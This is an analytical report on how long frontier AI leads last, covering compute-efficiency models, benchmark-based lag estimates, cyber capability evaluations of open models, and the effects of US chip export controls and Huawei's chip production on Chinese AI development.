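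Papers and people can take a developer further because they pass on the ability to do new research. Anthropic is the clearest case. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and by 2026 its models were among the strongest in the world. Its founders knew how to build a frontier model, but they also raised billions of dollars and obtained chips on a scale that Chinese developers can't easily match.

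Copying can still help a follower get ahead indirectly. A company that saves compute by distilling can spend it on its own experiments. Chinese laboratories publish original methods, and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing distillation would set them back only temporarily, with the worst effects on independent laboratories that lack the data of companies like ByteDance or Xiaomi. If one of these laboratories took the lead, American companies could copy it, and they would have far more chips to do it with.

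## How long does a lead last?

Even a follower that copies everything it can will reach each capability after the leader does. The *lag* is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and a follower reaching it. A short lag seems to favour the diffusion claim, but a country can stay six months behind for a decade without ever taking the lead.

### Efficiency helps the leader too

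In 2017 it cost more than 1,000 dollars to train a program that could classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost 5 dollars. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two consequences of falling costs. The *access effect* is that any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance.

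Better chips and better methods produce both effects by raising the performance a developer gets from any given investment. A follower can then reach an old capability for less money, while the leader can get higher performance for the same money.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a medium-sized firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and a capability that appears above a certain level of performance. The large company reaches that level first, then the firm, and finally the individual. By then the company has moved on to something better. The diffusion and hardware claims are therefore both partly right, because everyone eventually gets the capability but the large company gets it first.

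This simple version wrongly assumes that budgets stay fixed, that everyone learns of improvements at once, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. The largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap. Open weights and theft narrow it by letting other people use models they didn't pay to train.

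### Do small budgets catch up?

Hans Gundlach, who led the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, has also argued that the leader's advantage eventually disappears. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a scaling law for a model's loss, its error in predicting text:

Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every model, with a leader whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

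If 1,000 dollars initially buys 10²⁰ operations, the difference in loss between the leader and the small developer rises to about 0.20 in a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. At ten years, the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as the small developer for less than half its peak advantage. Loss cannot go below 1.7, and the leader gets close to that floor first, so it has little left to gain while the small developer catches up.

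Measured in time, however, the small developer falls further behind. It needs 1.93 years to match one year of the leader's growth in effective compute. It catches up with the leader's third-year model after almost six years, and the tenth-year model after more than nineteen. The lag grows without limit even as the difference in loss shrinks toward zero, so whether the two developers "converge" depends on whether the remaining small differences in loss matter.

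Pilz and colleagues disagree with Gundlach and colleagues about that assumption. Pilz and colleagues accept that a leader loses its advantage wherever performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would be of little use. But they expect the leader to stay ahead where there is no ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues build a ceiling into their model because they treat AI as learning to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning, training on artificial data or contests between AI systems. These exceptions cover a good deal of current AI, because frontier developers now rely heavily on the first two.

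A year later, the same group at MIT stated the exact condition for convergence. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the leader's and follower's scores will converge on any measure with an upper limit, however much faster the leader's compute grows. On a measure with no upper limit, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow, and its growth is reasonably regular. If effective compute grows exponentially, log *C* rises in a straight line, more steeply for the leader. The ratio of the two lines settles at a constant, so the gap in log log *C* does too. On a measure that grows in proportion to log *C*, as general capability seems to, the leader's advantage keeps growing.

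Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 and the follower's on one in 500, and that any mistake ruins the job. The leader's model completes a ten-step job about 99 per cent of the time, and the follower's about 98 per cent. If both error rates halve, that gap shrinks to half a percentage point. But the longest job the leader's model can finish half the time goes from about 690 steps to 1,390, and the follower's from about 350 to 690, so the gap in job length doubles. If error rates keep falling this way, the choice of model will soon matter little to a programmer who checks the work every few minutes, but it will matter more each year to one who wants to leave an AI working unattended for a week.

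A cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer has no extra value against human players, but it could still help against another chess program.

The early data on convergence are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, and the cheaper models caught up very quickly. When they compared models by parameter count instead, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

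### A formula for the lag

A simple formula can separate the effect of having fewer chips from the effect of learning methods late. It is an illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and the follower learns each new method *d* years after the leader. Let *c* be the yearly logarithmic growth rate of both countries' compute, and *a* that of methods.

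If the follower's compute starts at 1, then at time *t* the logarithm of its effective compute is *ct* + *a*(*t* − *d*), and the leader's is ln *R* + (*c* + *a*)*t*. A lag of *L* years means that the follower now has what the leader had *L* years ago:

ct + a(t − d) = ln R + (c + a)(t − L).

The terms in *t* cancel, which leaves

L = (ln R + a × d) / (c + a).

The table uses the earlier illustrative rates, in which compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so *c* is 1.50 and *a* is 1.10. A fourfold gain from distillation divides *R* by four.

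| Leader's advantage in compute | Delay in learning methods | Follower's gain from distillation | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | None | 11 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | None | 13 months |
| 100 times | None | None | 21 months |
| 10 times | None | 4 times | 4 months |
| 2.4 times | None | None | 4 months |
| None | 9½ months | None | 4 months |

A follower's lag depends on both hardware and information, and you can't tell from the lag alone how much each contributes. The last three rows describe different kinds of followers. One has a tenth of the leader's chips and copies well, one has nearly half as many chips as the leader, and one has just as many but learns everything late. Cutting off chip supplies would affect all three, but a ban on distillation would hurt only the first.

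The formula also shows why a very large hardware advantage can produce a fairly short lag. The lag depends on the logarithm of the leader's compute, so going from 10 times to 100 times the follower's compute adds less than a year to it. A lag of a few months is therefore weak evidence that the follower has nearly as many chips.

Two models in Epoch AI's data allow a rough check on whether better methods alone explain how quickly followers catch up. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on Epoch AI's capability index with about an eleventh of the compute. For better methods alone to explain this, they would have to cut the compute needed for a given capability about 170-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, which would explain a factor of three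 over that period and leave a factor of almost four unexplained. Either distillation or training aimed at the tests could account for the remainder. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, though, so the unexplained part could be much smaller or larger.

The model assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's compute grew 4.5-fold a year while the follower's only tripled, *R* would rise by half each year and the lag would lengthen by about two months a year.

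### General measures of the lag

Several of the best-known estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many *benchmarks*, or standard tests, into one score. The index treats each AI model as having a single underlying capability and each benchmark as having its own difficulty, and estimates both by finding the best fit to all the known results. A good score on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

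Using this index, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, they recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the two models as level if the open one was ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

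This rule is generous to open models. It counts Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, as having matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 the previous November, because the difference might be noise. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

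Chinese models have lagged further behind the frontier, on average, than open models have. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Part of the difference comes from the early years, when the best open models were often American, like Meta's Llama. Since the summer of 2024, the best open model and the best Chinese model have trailed by about the same amount.

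Both averages may be too short, because developers can tune a model for well-known tests. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests that this matters a good deal. Nine of the benchmarks have public questions, and the other eight keep at least some of theirs private. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed 4.3 months later. By 2026, the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. It had been shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since then on both kinds.

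The eight-month figure from private benchmarks could be somewhat too long. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Even so, a company's own work is more like a private benchmark than a public one, because no developer has tuned a model to it. Eight months is therefore probably a better guide than four for someone choosing a model for real work.

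### Hacking as a test case

The most careful measurements of the lag in a single field are for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

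The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short problems, but on the long attack it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new.

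Open models may therefore be further behind in sustained work than in single skills. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it doesn't know how to break into the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan.

That July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The gap was widest on the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target's computer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's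 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models averaged 20.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had completed it before, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 had caught up in being able to complete the attack at all, but it was still well behind in how reliably it could do so.

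UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests, and the simulated network has no defenders and was built with a way in. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get them to do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

A difference of 44 percentage points doesn't translate directly into months, and later results give a better idea of the time involved. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 scored about where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier on a cyber version of the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. (Open models were also about seven months behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs, so the cyber figure isn't unusual.)

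The same month, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. The lag was four months to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release and five to the publication of its weights.

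AISI's cyber test results are strong evidence that advances in AI spread quickly. In the spring of 2026, closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. In July, the institute said it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would make the same jumps. By November, anyone could download a model that matched the best closed models from June on these tests.

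### One model, several lags

The length of a lead depends heavily on how it is measured, as Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot, its developer, chose to publish results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks older, on 30 of them, and Claude Fable 5, which was five weeks older, on 12. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to work as an agent. None tested cyberattacks or chemistry, and there was little serious mathematics.

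Kimi K3's estimated lag depends on the benchmark. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short programming problems, scaling01 puts it about a month and a half behind. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Analysts can therefore cite accurate figures to argue either that China has caught up or that it hasn't.

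Companies also don't release everything they have. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Measuring the lag from when a capability first exists, rather than from when it is announced, would add those six weeks. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low partly because its index can't include models that nobody outside the company has been able to test. Followers can also delay announcements, but a follower trying to prove that it has caught up has less reason to wait.

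Nearly all the published figures measure the lag backwards, as the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now. People who plan for the future usually want to know how long the follower will take to become as good as the leader is now. The two lags differ if the leader is improving faster. Mythos Preview did not affect Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 was nowhere near its level. Looking forward, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's general level in late December 2026, about eight and a half months after Mythos Preview's launch. A trend fitted to all the leading Chinese models gave 11 months. These forecasts are roughly twice the backward-looking figure, though they rest on straight lines fitted to a few models.

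A leader could therefore make a huge leap without at first changing the usual measure of its lead. The leap would appear in the statistics only when the follower took unusually long to match it.

The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a follower four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long. If the doubling took eight months, a follower four months behind could handle tasks about 70 per cent as long.

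The opposite mistake is to assume that a shorter lag means the follower is catching up. In the lag formula, faster progress in methods makes *L* smaller even if *R* doesn't change. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, a follower with a tenth of the compute is seven months behind instead of 11, even though it is no closer to the leader in effective compute.

### What are a few months worth?

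Even a short lag gives time to prepare, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". For cyberattacks, the measured buffer is roughly four to seven months when attackers can rent enough chips, and somewhat longer when they have only a single computer at home. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

Whether half a year is enough depends on how long the defence takes. A software company with early access to the best closed model can search its own code and repair the flaws within weeks. But a repair protects only the people who have installed it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about 1,000 dollars each. Mozilla had published these fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users. The lead had already ended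 for this skill, and faster updates would have helped more than another month of secrecy.

Some defences take far longer to put in place than any lag measured so far. An electricity company can't replace its control equipment in six months. In biology, defence may be harder than attack even when the defender has the better model. For example, Pilz and colleagues say a very capable protein-prediction model might not help defenders find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

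The buffer is also useful only once somebody notices that it has begun. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not discover every dangerous capability before they release a model. If discovery takes two months, a five-month buffer leaves three usable months. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) therefore treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do.

For misuse, having a capability at all matters most, because a criminal who gets a tool six months late can still use it. Between companies or states, the value of being first depends on what the leader can keep after the follower catches up. Pilz and colleagues note that a company can use an early lead to build its model into products that customers find hard to leave, and early profits can pay for the next generation of chips. An intelligence service that breaks into a rival's network during a six-month lead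 may still have access years later.

In some contests, even a tiny lead is enough to win. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its competitors can take most of the profit, and a government contract may go to whichever model scores highest. Fogelson and colleagues point out that such prizes can keep going to the developer with the most compute even when the models become almost equally good. A follower that is always six months behind would lose all of these contests, even though it could do everything the winner could do six months earlier.

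## Have limits on chip sales held back those they target?

If power in AI comes from hardware, a country that can't buy advanced chips should fall behind. The United States has used export controls to try to make this happen to China since October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a *natural experiment* on the question, a real-world change that lets researchers compare what happened before and after. They have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. Their effect on Chinese models is harder to see, and the strongest signs of an effect appeared only in November 2026.

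### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls by requiring exporters to get a licence. Its first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The chip rule set one limit for how fast a chip does arithmetic and another for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both.

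Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and the H800. They did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, which made them legal. BIS banned them a year later with a much stricter limit on arithmetic, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 but has memory fast enough to make it very good at inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped sales in April 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

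Washington then began to relax the rules. It allowed the H20 again in July 2025, and in January 2026 it began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) were fairly strict. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory had to check every shipment, and buyers had to keep banned organisations from using the chips remotely.

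By then China was imposing its own limits. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed them, and deliveries of the H200 were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first H200s arrived in August under Chinese import licences. Each buyer had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). At an assumed $30,000 each, those sales come to about 80,000 chips.

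Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But if a Japanese or Malaysian company owned the chips, a Chinese customer could generally use them over the internet. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described such deals as neither secret nor illicit. Tencent, for instance, had agreed to pay a Japanese provider 1.2 billion dollars for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

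### The rule of 19 November 2026

A new BIS rule limits this kind of rental. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

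A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, the figures in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Tencent's Japanese deal is about 45 times the limit.

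A Chinese company can still do useful work below the limit, but training a frontier model would take a long time. At the rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need six months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1 and more than eight years to match its estimate for GPT-5.

The rule also closes some obvious loopholes in the limit. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one, and the rule applies to owners who switch their chips to Chinese customers after importing them. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

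### How many chips can Huawei make?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a good measure of how well China can replace the chips it can't buy. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a September 2026 study by Epoch AI, which estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. In *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power, Huawei will produce about 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million.

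Because memory is the scarcest component, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper memory of the kind found in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

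Either version of the Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100, and the older 910C, which has larger dies, is worth about three quarters of one. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s therefore supply about 540,000 H100-equivalents and the 910Cs about 330,000, which together come close to Epoch AI's total. Nvidia's 2026 chips average almost four H100-equivalents each.

Only 240,000 of Huawei's chips use HBM made in China. As Washington prepared to restrict HBM in late 2024, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in a few months. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on Chinese suppliers and smugglers.

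To forecast later years, Epoch AI started with outside estimates of how many wafers the Chinese memory maker CXMT will devote to HBM. Those estimates rise to 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Epoch AI subtracted expected manufacturing losses, assumed Huawei would get 65 to 75 per cent of the remaining memory, and allowed five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia might make nearly 100 million.

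Epoch AI then split the gap in output into two main parts:

Gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

For 2026, counting only Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM, this is 73 × 2.7, or almost 200. For 2028, it is 11 × 9, or about 100. China's memory supply improves quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve so much faster that Huawei gains little from it. Memory restrictions limit Huawei most now, but by 2028 the older restrictions on lithography machines will matter more, because they stop Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from making denser chips.

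The same study puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the arithmetic power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The first Ascend chip likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024, is due in late 2028.

### How far could the forecast be wrong?

The estimate for smuggled memory is the least certain number in the study. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory whose revenue had risen sharply, attributed the increase to smuggling, and assumed a price of 15 dollars per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. But even a large error would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than 40 billion dollars, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

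H100-equivalents also leave out the speed of a chip's memory, which often limits inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2028 is 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's, rather than 1 per cent. If Huawei's 950DT costs 20,000 dollars and Nvidia's B300 costs 40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei's immature software leaves more of each chip's computing power unused than Nvidia's does.

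Huawei's plans can change quickly too. In Epoch AI's full study, Huawei's chips double in performance with each of the next two generations, a fourfold gain. A week before Somala and Bye published their summary, Huawei presented a faster schedule that aims for a sevenfold gain, partly by designing the chips for less precise arithmetic. Even if the new schedule raised Huawei's 2028 output of computing power by three quarters, the total would still be less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

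Huawei is strongest at connecting chips. Nvidia's standard system links 72 of them, while a new Huawei system is designed to link 8,192. On paper, those 8,192 chips have as much arithmetic power as about 1,200 Nvidia B300s. A very large system can spread the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model over many weak chips. But in Nvidia's system every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed, while in Huawei's the speed depends on how far apart the chips are. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows its system down. Better connections can get more work out of each chip, but Huawei still has to manufacture thousands of chips for a system this size.

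For the 2030s, Huawei is relying on stacking one logic die on top of another, which fits more transistors in a chip without finer lithography. It reports that stacking raised the transistor density of a phone chip by 54 per cent. The method suits China because its packaging industry is strong and export controls don't cover many of the tools. But large dies are much harder to stack than small ones. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate that would leave half of stacked phone chips working, only about 1 per cent of stacks the size of an AI chip would work. Huawei's first stacked Ascend AI chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies.

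Huawei's output could grow very quickly if China solved its memory problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. Epoch AI modelled a case in which China's production of HBM wafers grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a huge change for China, but it is at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

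### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they needed. A developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software, but one that can't has to use Huawei's chips, and Huawei learns what to fix from its complaints. Something similar happened with etching equipment after American suppliers left. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says that Chinese chips seem to have spread faster as the controls tightened, first for inference and now for some training.

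Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this and several similar claims. The cluster would plausibly have enough computing power. If each chip did half the work of an H100, the cluster could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, several times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The hard part would be keeping so many chips running together.

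Most Chinese developers have preferred foreign chips when they could get them. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. In 2026, leading Chinese developers were looking for ways to rent Nvidia's new Rubin chips because they doubted that Chinese hardware would catch up soon, according to *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* in Tom's Hardware.

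It is also hard to know how much of the shift to Chinese chips the controls caused. China made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal years before 2022. And when Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, the Chinese government held back imports. If China protects its chipmakers from foreign competition anyway, allowing more American chip sales there won't necessarily slow those companies down.

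Even if the controls did speed up Chinese chipmaking, they could still have reduced China's total computing power, and a rough calculation suggests that they did. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and some smaller markets under the same restrictions had been bringing in 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had gone on buying a fifth of the world's AI chips, it would now have 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the main chip designers. ChinaTalk estimates that it obtained about 0.9 million from abroad, legally or illegally, and another 0.9 million from Chinese companies. Even if those Chinese chips existed only because of the controls, they would replace less than a third of the 3.1 million missing foreign chips. China's share might have fallen without controls, since American companies have increased their spending so quickly, but the conclusion would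 change only if that share had fallen by more than half.

### Where did the computing power for Chinese models come from?

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months since 2023, partly because the early controls let through a lot of good hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, according to its technical report. Those chips were legal to sell to China for a year, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000. The H800's one serious weakness was slow communication between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around it by reserving 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for moving data.

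ChinaTalk tried to count all the computing power that Chinese organisations could use, by every route.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
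| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second analyst at ChinaTalk worked backwards from how much computing power China's AI industry seemed to need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This estimate involved much more guessing, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

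The third row includes a good deal of foreign hardware. Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the computing power in it, and many of its 910C chips contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the controls by buying about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company. China's own factories therefore contributed less than it appears from the table.

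Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. The first method estimated how many chips leave the legal market by adding up every known allegation and then allowing for undiscovered cases. The known allegations total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting 2.5 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The second method estimated how many chips arrive in China by multiplying the number of sellers that journalists had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

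The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, which could be 10 per cent or 80 per cent. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, studied Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and concluded in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that restricted chips were still reaching China.

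Renting was probably the largest route, and the least documented. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that China rented between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the capacity cloud companies had left to rent after serving the leading American laboratories, so the true figure is probably much closer to the lower one. Even the lower figure would have increased China's computing power by more than 60 per cent.

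Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for the development of Moonshot's Kimi K3. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips could be used for large training runs, because the data centres are too far away. This seems wrong, since chips in training constantly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and it makes little difference if the engineers are thousands of kilometres away.

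The table leaves out distillation, which saved Chinese developers some computing of their own.

### Should the controls have had a visible effect on models?

The lag formula from the previous section suggests that even effective controls would lengthen Chinese models' lag only slightly, so the short lag doesn't show that the controls have failed. At the same illustrative growth rates, halving a follower's computing power adds (ln 2)/2.60 years, or about three months, to its lag. Estimates of the same Chinese model's lag differ by more than that between benchmarks.

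ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China leaves about 17 million for everyone else, roughly six times as many. If the United States had all 17 million, the formula would give China a lag of about eight months, close to the measured average of seven. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores distillation and treats each country as a single developer.

The controls may have had more effect on how widely Chinese companies can offer their models than on how good the best ones are. Developers can save their scarce chips for one important training run and do less of everything else. Comparing only the best models would not reveal these cutbacks.

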